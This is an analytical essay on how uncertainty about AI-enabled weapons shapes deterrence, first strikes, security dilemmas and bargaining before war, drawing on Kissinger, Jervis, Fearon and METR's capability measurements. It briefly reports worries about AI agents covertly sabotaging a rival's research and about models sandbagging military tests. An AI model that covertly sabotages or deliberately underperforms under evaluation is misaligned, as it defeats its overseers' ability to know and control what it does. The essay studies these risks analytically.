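# Weapons of Unknown Strength: How Uncertainty about AI-Enabled Arms Affects War, First Strikes and Secrecy

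## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI-enabled weapon is any means of attack whose effect depends heavily on artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers cyber operations, drones, software that finds targets, and weapons designed with AI's help. A state's rivals often cannot tell how strong its AI-enabled weapons are, and sometimes the state itself cannot. Opacity means that outsiders cannot see what a state's weapons or programmes can do, either because the state hides them or because the technology leaves little to see.

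Opacity could make war more or less likely. A leader who cannot predict how a war would go may decide not to start one, or may assume the worst, hurry to catch up and, in a crisis, strike first.

### The case for alarm

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, made the pessimistic case in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay drawn from their book *Genesis*. They argued that states unable to tell how they compare with their rivals in AI will expect the worst of each other and act on that expectation.

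Kissinger and colleagues think leaders already believe that a small advantage could decide a future war and that AI could supply it. If one state then acquired superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, it might well want first to stop anyone else from getting it. It would also expect its rivals to think the same way. It could try to stop them without open war. Kissinger and colleagues point to Stuxnet, a computer worm uncovered in 2010 that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and they imagine AI agents sabotaging a rival's research while hiding their tracks.

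Knowing who is ahead is also difficult. Developers already train the largest models on networks cut off from the internet. Companies and governments may "go dark" and stop publishing, or publish false results that AI has helped to fabricate. Even without deception, the ranking would be doubtful, because a larger model does not always beat several smaller ones, skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another, and a well-timed breakthrough could suddenly reverse the order. The three write that governments in this position "could not be blamed" for acting out of extreme suspicion. These governments would put speed and secrecy before safety, and might rush AI into service as a deterrent before it was ready.

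The essay takes its historical precedent from Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on atomic fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported the spontaneous fission of uranium in the American journal Physical Review. According to Ptak, a dealer in science books, their paper directly concerned hundreds of nuclear physicists but then faded from attention. Flyorov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and Soviet officials to restart nuclear research when he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

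Moscow had other evidence besides the silence in the journals. The historian David Holloway said in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2018) that a spy passed on a British government report in October 1941 saying that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on it. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books leaves open whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made any difference. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. As late as May 1945, its leaders were asking for another 400 people. The crash programme began after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people.

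The episode gives more support to the claim that secrecy can reveal a weapon than to the claim that signs of a hidden weapon start a race. Secrecy did give the American project away, but the Soviet Union responded with only a modest laboratory and didn't start racing until after a public demonstration of the bomb. This is an imperfect test, because in 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare for a bomb that might be years off.

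Kissinger and colleagues also offer the least support for the step from ignorance to haste. Elsewhere in the same essay, they say that awareness of one's own shortcomings has produced restraint in the past. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, also challenges the premise of ignorance, expecting decision-makers to end up better informed despite the attention to AI's role in spreading disinformation. Events since 2024 do not settle the matter. In September 2026 Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described rival AI companies asking for a slower pace, but thought their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A government that fears a foreign army may also behave differently from a company.

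### Deterrence and first strikes

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* said that the United States dropped atomic bombs when no other country had them, but that once others did, the consequences of using one were so severe that no country has used one since. This one case cannot prove that deterrence works, because peace between the nuclear powers may have had other causes. But it shows that deterrence depends on the opponent's expectations, so a weapon the opponent has never heard of cannot deter it.

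Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. A second-strike force has to survive a disarming strike, also called counterforce, which aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first when war looks possible. Two countries that keep their missiles in submarines at sea are close to it. They would be far from it if they instead relied on bombers parked in rows on open airfields, because the side that attacked first would keep its air force and the other would lose its own. Each side would know that the other could gain by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling showed how this mutual fear of surprise attack can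 grow, as each side's fear gives it more reason to strike first, which makes the other more afraid.

A state that strikes first may be launching a preemptive attack or a preventive war. In a preemptive attack, it believes an enemy is about to attack and tries to strike first. In a preventive war, it faces no immediate attack but expects a rival to grow stronger and prefers to fight now. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War of Fog* illustrates the difference with two examples from the debate over President George W. Bush's policy. Israel acted preemptively in 1967 because Arab armies had drawn up for battle, while Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor was preventive. Bush's officials thought the distinction made no practical difference, and opacity strengthens their view. A cyber operation, unlike an army massing on a border, may need no visible mobilisation, and a government that cannot tell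 whether an attack is days or years away will struggle to say which kind of war it is starting.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, even if it doesn't mean to threaten them. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which used the British and German navies before the First World War as an illustration. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain saw it only as an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, reasoned that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British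 any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considered this half correct, because Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether technology and geography favour the attacker or the defender, and on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. These two factors combine to give four possible situations. If attack has the advantage and all preparations look alike, a state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone if defence has the advantage and defensive preparations are recognisable. When the strength of an AI-enabled weapon is unknown, a government may not know which of the four situations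 it is in.

Vulnerability also matters. Jervis modeled the problem as a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other, and he asked how much a player loses by cooperating while the other cheats. If a state can bear that loss, it can wait to see what its rival does before it chooses. But if a surprise attack could destroy it, it has to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

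His example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was so large that the Soviet Union could take the lead without endangering the country. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how large the margin was, and they could not test it because the weapon did not yet exist. Much of the present argument about superintelligence is similar.

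### What a state may not know

A government may not know whether a rival has a weapon, how well the weapon works, or what the rival intends to do with it. In practice, a government can know one of these things without knowing the others, as the Soviet view of the American bomb shows.

The Soviet government had some of the best-placed spies in history, and by the summer of 1945 it had no doubt that the American atomic bomb was coming. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium design. But Moscow knew less about the bomb's power. Shortly before the first test, Soviet agents reported an expected yield of 5 kilotons, equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The first Soviet bomb, which followed the same design, later released about 20 kilotons. Holloway says the American weapon proved more destructive than Soviet leaders had anticipated. They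 seem to have known least about American intentions. Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and he believes Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise. Stalin brought the Soviet attack on Japan forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could collect the territory and rights his allies had promised him.

The Americans did worse at judging whether a Soviet bomb existed. The first Soviet test, in 1949, shocked US intelligence, which had expected the work to take twice as long, according to Houghton. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had been wrong in the other direction. According to Holloway, his first target was 1947, two years before the test.

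An adversary's intentions may matter more than they did then. Kissinger and colleagues expect AI to make weapons so exact that strategists will mainly have to judge what an adversary wants, with its capabilities more or less known. This is hard to reconcile with their own claim that nobody will be able to tell who is ahead. A weapon can be accurate in tests while its owner's overall strength remains uncertain, and a leader deciding whether to fight would have to guess at that overall strength.

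### Hidden strength and shared ignorance

A weapon's strength can be uncertain in two ways. In cases of hidden strength, the owner knows how well the weapon works but the rival does not, which economists call private information. In cases of shared ignorance, neither the owner nor the rival knows how well it works.

The American plutonium bomb went through both kinds of uncertainty within a month. Until the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nobody knew whether the design would work or how powerful it would be, though Los Alamos could make a far better guess than Tokyo. After the test, the Americans knew but the Japanese did not. Everybody knew after the United States used the design on Nagasaki on 9 August. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper that models competition between AI developers, compares the same three cases, in which information about capability is unknown, private or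 public.

Hidden strength and shared ignorance are likely to affect war differently. When strength is hidden, one state knows how strong its weapons are, and sharing that information could settle the dispute. The state may keep it secret, because the rival could use it to prepare a defence. Or it may announce its strength and not be believed, because weak states also claim to be strong. A rival that does not believe the claim may refuse terms it would have accepted had it known the truth, and the state with the weapons, confident of winning, may fight. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this problem.

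When neither side knows how strong a weapon is, its owner has no private knowledge of its strength to disclose. An inspector with complete access would learn only what the owner knows, and learning more would require testing the weapon or using it. The owner also has reason to hesitate, since the weapon may fail when used. But two equally ignorant sides can still make different guesses, and if each guesses in its own favour, both may expect to win.

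The essay by Kissinger and colleagues draws on both situations without separating them. It describes laboratories that stop publishing, which creates hidden strength, and the difficulty of ranking AI models at all, which is closer to shared ignorance. Most real programmes will contain some of each. An air force, for example, may know exactly how its drones performed in trials but have little idea how they would fare against an enemy's jamming.

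### Caution or fear

Intuitively, uncertainty about a weapon's strength should make both sides cautious. A general with an untested weapon cannot promise the government that it will work, and the opposing general cannot promise that it will fail, so neither has a plan worth risking the country on. Deterrence has never required certainty, and a modest chance of ruinous retaliation may be enough to prevent an attack.

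The opposite intuition, that uncertainty makes war more likely, also has a long history. Kissinger and colleagues write that for most of the past, commanders could know with reasonable certainty what enemy forces could do and where they were, and that this knowledge made restraint possible. Without it, restraint may be lost. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* cites historians who blame strategic uncertainty, together with rigid alliance blocs, for the outbreak of war in 1914, when a minor event tested the perceived balance of power. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* also draws on history to warn that AI may make war more likely. Specialists have not agreed on where the danger lies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race to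 build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or from the ambiguous period before it arrives.

Both intuitions can be true of the same weapon at once. Its owner may doubt that it works and hold back, while the rival, who must plan for the possibility that it works, concludes that waiting is the more dangerous choice.

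## Why the strength of AI-enabled weapons is hard to know

At least six features of AI make a weapon's strength hard to judge. Some produce hidden strength, where only the rival is uncertain, while others make the owner uncertain too.

When a country tests a nuclear weapon, the explosion shakes the ground, and seismologists in other countries can estimate how powerful it was. The missile that carries the bomb may still miss, but outsiders know what will happen if it arrives. A laboratory test of an AI system gives outsiders no comparable evidence of its strength. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on AI in defence, attributes this partly to AI being software and partly to a history of misleading claims that hid how much of the work people were doing.

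Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures from US defence, intelligence and the nuclear weapons laboratories for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. None of the interviewees felt able to predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, spoke of "massive uncertainty" among decision-makers, who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

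Pruet and colleagues list the twelve technical questions they think matter most. Several concern force and deterrence, such as when AI will speed up militarily useful science and how far it will lower the cost of cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Others concern resources, including whether computing power will become decisive for national power. The rest concern what states can learn about each other, such as whether AI can work out secrets from unprotected information, or make major discoveries inside a data centre where outsiders would see little. The paper serves OpenAI's interests in one way, by concluding that governments need better information from AI companies. But OpenAI can't yet answer most of these questions about its own technology, so a spy inside the company couldn't either.

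In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) separates uncertainty from opacity. She describes uncertainty about how fast AI will advance and which military uses will suit it best, and adds that differences in strategic culture may make both worse. The United States and China, for instance, have struggled to agree on what human control of an AI-enabled weapon means. AI is opaque, in Lonergan's account, because even a model's engineers have trouble tracing how it reached an answer and because companies keep their models and training data to themselves. The first problem leaves engineers in much the same position as foreign spies, whereas commercial secrecy keeps only outsiders from knowing.

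### Software cannot be counted

During the Cold War, analysts could count missile silos and bombers in satellite photographs. AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) put it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Analysts can, however, count the hardware that AI runs on. A satellite-imagery specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence, said that analysts can follow the construction of the largest data centres using commercial images and announcements of chip purchases.

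Even the count of hardware is incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so a determined intelligence service would probably find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

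According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A much larger site could perhaps avoid the power grid by using its own reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Developers can also spread training over many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a growing obstacle to detection.

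Even a complete count of chips would not show what they are being used for, which is the most important fact. The same building can run a chatbot one day and search for flaws in a foreign power grid's software the next, and it will look the same from above. Observers can sometimes spot an implausible claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But suspecting that the claim is false would not tell observers what the company really used the computing for.

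This difficulty affects only the rival, because a state that runs a secret programme knows what it is running. That state can therefore have a real advantage that nobody else has taken into account.

### The strongest models stay inside companies

Lonergan says that private companies, rather than armed forces, produce most advances in AI. These companies have commercial reasons to keep their best work to themselves, and outsiders mostly see the models they choose to release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, publishes a running record of its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warns readers not to treat it as a complete list of the most capable models.

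METR has had more access to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, than most outsiders. It examined the company's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A foreign government can therefore read the assessment's conclusion but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

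METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic knew more than its competitors, but it still did not know its own rate of progress with any precision.

Companies also complicate the idea of an "owner", because the company that built a model may know how strong it is while the government that would use it in war does not. A defence ministry that relies on published results could know little more about the best model in its own country than a foreign ministry does. The defence ministry can ask the company, and a rival can try to steal the information. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. So this uncertainty mainly affects the rival and, to a lesser extent, the owner's government,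 and good spies could reduce it.

### Test results are a poor guide to performance

A government with full access to a model will want to test it. The best-known measure of general ability is METR's time horizon, and its problems show how little the government may learn from a good score.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as the time a person needs rises:

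chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert takes, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

A model's success rate can vary widely around that average, even on tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning an operation would need to know which of these groups it belonged to, and the horizon doesn't show that. METR calls AI abilities "jagged" compared with people's, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude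 across different kinds of economically valuable work.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

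AI performance is hardest to measure on long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An intelligence agency could therefore be fairly confident that a rival's models were improving and still be very wrong about how good they were.

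METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research have become harder to measure as they have grown. Work that calls for judgement is the hardest to score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models have, however, gone from clearly below METR's standard on this kind of task to borderline above it within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Much of what an army would want AI to do in a war is also hard to check.

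Scores on neat tasks are also a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary office work, let alone in combat. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's critics object that the benchmark index behind the projections may not be the best one. Even if the true gap is much smaller, it appeared when models were working for the companies that built them and no enemy was trying to make them fail.

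Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. Since late 2024, models have been able to use more computing power to reason before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to know what a model can do, because many tasks that are impossible with little reasoning become possible with enough. A test that uses little computing power therefore shows only the minimum a model can do. A state with larger data centres than the developer's might find abilities in the model that the developer never saw.

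Dumbacher (2025) warns in *The Path of Most Resistance* that military testers will have to reckon with "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test.

These problems leave the weapon's owner, as well as its rival, unsure of its strength, and letting inspectors into the laboratory would be of limited help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could, among other things, let one state prove to another that a model lacks some dangerous ability. But the paper acknowledges that nobody yet has reliable tests that withstand deliberate manipulation, and that it would be hard to list every worrying ability in advance.

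### The opponent adapts

The effect of most AI-enabled weapons, unlike the power of a nuclear explosion, depends heavily on the opponent, who will try to jam, deceive or hide from them.

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly an opponent's response can change a weapon's value. Jamming cut the radio links that pilots used to steer small drones, so both armies began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Dumbacher mentions the Ukrainian fields now covered in discarded cable as a reminder that opponents would respond to advanced AI as well. A test in 2021 would have shown how well a radio-controlled drone flew, but not how it would fare against the jammers of 2024.

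AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side looking for them. Lonergan cites the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images without decoys might do badly against an opponent that uses AI to produce convincing ones. The software's owner can test it on decoys of its own, but these only reflect its guess about what the opponent will do.

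Small differences in ability may also matter enormously or not at all. Pruet and colleagues discuss how many moves ahead an AI system can plan. Some operations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive unless the planner can see far enough ahead to notice what follows. They mention the reorganisation of supply lines as a classic case. If only one side can plan past that point, it can set traps the other will not avoid. Planning further ahead gains nothing if it still falls short of that point. The value of a side's planning system therefore depends on how far ahead the opponent's system can plan, which that side doesn't know.

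In each of these cases, the attacker knows its own weapon and the defender knows its own defences, but neither can predict what will happen when the two meet. They could predict better by pooling what they know, but that would help each defeat the other, so they usually find out when the weapon is used.

Cyber operations can make even the strength of a state's ordinary forces uncertain. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already broken into its systems. It would count its missiles correctly but overestimate how many it could fire, and the opponent would know more about those missiles than it did.

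### Weapons research can move out of sight

AI might also change weapons that contain no AI, by speeding up the science behind them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, so sensors in 2040 would reach a level otherwise expected in about 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of what its planners had expected it to face at the end of its service life.

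Pruet and colleagues suggest one way AI might make submarines easier to detect. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and superconductors, which carry current without resistance, are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. They work only when very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. If AI helped to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, a large network of detectors would become more practical. As of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

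The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to make the consequences clear, and experts disagree widely about whether anything like it will happen. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast him with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down if good predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories. NATO's science organisation expects AI to disrupt the pace of research, but the technical uncertainties are too large for numerical estimates.

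If the acceleration comes, outsiders may see less of it than they saw of earlier weapons research. Major advances have so far needed many people and a lot of money, and Pruet and colleagues think this helped stability by making research more visible to rivals. If AI systems did the research, no physicists would need to stop publishing, so a rival could not infer a secret programme from their silence, as Flyorov did. Pruet and colleagues write that advances made within a small data centre might be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

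Secrecy is most plausible for discoveries in mathematics and software, which need no factory. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. A submarine detector is harder to hide because somebody has to make the material, test it in seawater and lay the network, and a rival could notice any of these steps.

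Neither side knows whether a discovery is possible until one of them makes it. That side can then become stronger overnight without its rival knowing, and without any event that outsiders could record.

### Estimates go out of date

Even a good estimate of a rival's AI soon goes out of date. In mid-January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new Anthropic model had reached an estimated 12 hours and that the forecast already looked much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

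Horizons have begun to grow faster. METR originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so a year-old estimate would have been too low by a factor of a little over three. The plot that METR used before its November 2026 update showed them doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, an estimate is too low by a factor of nearly three after six months and eight after a year. These figures are mostly for software tasks, and an eightfold improvement in programmers' tools doesn't make an army eight times stronger. But a defence ministry that takes two years to assess a foreign cyber programme will be describing models that the programme has long since replaced.

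If AI improved steadily, analysts could correct an old estimate by extrapolation. Pruet and colleagues also consider abrupt jumps, which no trend line would predict, and "spiky" AI that becomes extraordinary in a few narrow areas, as they think is happening in cybersecurity. Which of these happens affects a state's reasons for attacking a rival's programme early.

Rapid progress in AI adds more to the rival's uncertainty than to the owner's, because the owner sees new models first. But the owner has trouble keeping up too. By the time its armed forces have tested a model, written procedures for it and trained people to use it, there will be a better one that they haven't tried.

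### How much military adoption reveals

Sceptics reply that this exaggerates the uncertainty, because AI can win wars only through armed forces, which are slow and fairly easy to watch. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other things, and doubts that it resembles a nuclear weapon. Dumbacher argues that AI has no military effect until somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it, and that an army that can't absorb it can't benefit from having it available.

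Much of this absorption happens in public or close to it. Governments publish budgets, award contracts and hold exercises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists publicly announced partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies. Lonergan reports that the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect AI to help armies most with organisation, planning and logistics. If they are right, its benefits will arrive through reforms that take years and involve thousands of people, the kind of change that foreign attachés have long watched.

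Lonergan makes the same point against those who fear a sudden breakthrough. They assume that outsiders could tell when a state had crossed the critical threshold and that its armed forces would then use the new ability effectively. Neither is certain, and a company could build an extremely capable model that its country's army fails to use for years.

The reply is a good one for aircraft, ships and large drone forces. A state can't secretly equip and train fifty brigades, and rivals can get some idea of what the brigades can do by watching them train. But a rival that sees a state adopt AI learns mainly that the state is using it, and much less about how well it works. A press release about a partnership doesn't include the software's error rate. An update can also change how a drone already in service finds its targets without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

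The argument is weakest for cyber operations. A small team can use a new model against a foreign network without new equipment or large exercises, and the infrastructure that Dumbacher says AI must connect to belongs to the victim. A rival may therefore see no sign of adoption before the attack.

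## How uncertainty about strength affects bargaining before a war

Governments that cannot measure each other's AI-enabled weapons may disagree about who would win a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that most wars begin with such a disagreement. In an extract on the blog wiser today (2007), he calls war "a dispute about the measurement of power" and doubts that anyone can objectively compare the strength of two countries in peacetime. Leaders act on their own idea of how power is distributed, and only the end of a war gives them a reliable measurement.

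Blainey also attacked the belief that a balance of power keeps the peace. According to a 1973 review of his book in Kirkus Reviews, he thought war was less likely when one side was clearly stronger. Two evenly matched countries can each expect to win, whereas a small country facing a much larger one usually knows it is weaker. If Blainey is right, a large lead in AI might also prevent war, but only if the country that was behind could see that lead.

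If two governments disagree about their strength and a war would be expensive, they have good reason to share what they know about it before they fight. Blainey does not explain what stops them.

### Why a settlement should always exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. Whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand.

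Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would cost each side 10. Both think A has a 0.55 chance of winning. A therefore expects 55 minus 10, or 45, from a war. B expects 45 minus 10, or 35, so B would rather let A have anything up to 65 than fight. Any settlement that gives A between 45 and 65 is better than war for both of them.

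These settlements make up the bargaining range, which is 20 wide, equal to the two countries' combined losses from fighting. If A acquired a better weapon and both sides agreed that A's chance of winning had risen to 0.75, the range would move to between 65 and 85 but stay just as wide. B would have to give up more, but because both sides agree on how strong the weapon is, it doesn't by itself give either of them a new reason to fight.

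Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are fighting over and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling. He considers both assumptions mild. Even if a province is hard to split, one side can pay the other for it, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. He finds two other explanations for why bargaining fails more convincing. One is that states have private information about their strength or resolve and gain by misrepresenting it. The other is that they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, especially when power is shifting.

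### How much disagreement it takes

Now suppose A thinks it has a 0.70 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.40. A expects 70 minus 10 from a war, so it won't accept less than 60. B expects 60 minus 10, so it won't let A have more than 50. No division of the 100 satisfies both.

The general condition follows from the same steps. Let V be the value of what is in dispute, cA and cB the costs of war to each side, pA the chance of winning that A gives itself, and pB the chance that B gives A. A demands at least pA × V − cA, and B concedes at most pB × V + cB. A settlement exists as long as A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which simplifies to:

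pA − pB ≤ (cA + cB) / V

Bargaining therefore fails when the two estimates differ by more than the total cost of war divided by the stakes. In the example that limit is 20/100, or 0.20, and the estimates differ by 0.30. If A's estimate had been 0.60 and B's 0.45, a difference of 0.15, they could still have settled on anything between 50 and 55.

Bargaining can fail even when only one side expects to win. Suppose A gives itself a 0.45 chance of winning and B gives A only a 0.20 chance. A thinks it will probably lose and B is confident of winning, but the gap of 0.25 between their estimates rules out a settlement.

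The direction of the disagreement matters as much as its size. If A gives itself only a 0.40 chance of winning and B gives A 0.70, each side is pessimistic, and both would accept any settlement between 30 and 80. In Fearon's bargaining model, two governments therefore find it easier to agree when both assume the worst about their chances. Kissinger and colleagues fear that governments unable to rank themselves in AI will assume the worst. If that pessimism is dangerous, it must be for some reason other than its effect on bargaining, such as the pressure to strike first.

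The condition also suggests that disagreements about AI matter most in disputes where the losses from war would be small relative to the stakes. If the two sides would together lose more in a war than the thing they are fighting over is worth, the limit is above 1 and no disagreement about the odds can exceed it. Losses in a large nuclear war would be that high in almost any dispute, but those in a border clash fought mostly by drones might not be. If each side's losses in such a clash were only 2% of the value of what is in dispute, a gap of more than 0.04 would be enough to prevent a settlement. A belief that the winner of an AI race would dominate the world would also lower the limit, by raising the stakes.

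### The same weapon with and without a secret

Uncertainty alone does not create a gap between the two estimates. Suppose A has built an AI-enabled weapon that it has never tried against a real opponent. A has a 0.80 chance of winning a war if the weapon works and a 0.30 chance if it fails. Both countries think the two possibilities are equally likely, and neither knows anything more. Both therefore estimate A's chance of winning at 0.55, the average of the two, so A still demands at least 45 and B still concedes up to 65. The range of settlements they would both accept is the same as before, even though they are very unsure how a war would go. If their leaders dislike gambles, the range is wider.

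The outcome changes if A tests the weapon and keeps the result secret. A will then insist on at least 70 if the weapon works, but will accept 20 if it doesn't. B knows about the test but not the result, and has to decide what to offer.

This is an example of the risk-return trade-off, which *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) describes as one of the most widely accepted rationalist explanations for war. Suppose A now holds almost none of the 100, and B can make one final offer. If B offers 70, A accepts whatever the test showed, and B keeps 30. If B offers 20, A accepts if the weapon failed, and B keeps 80. If the weapon works, A fights, which leaves B with an expected 20 minus 10, or 10. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the low offer is worth 45 to B on average, compared with 30 for the safe one. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts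 a one-in-two risk of war.

| Who knows whether the weapon works | Least that A will accept | B's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 45 | None |
| Only A | 70 if it works, 20 if it fails | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Both | 70 if it works, 20 if it fails | 70 if it works, 20 if it fails | None |

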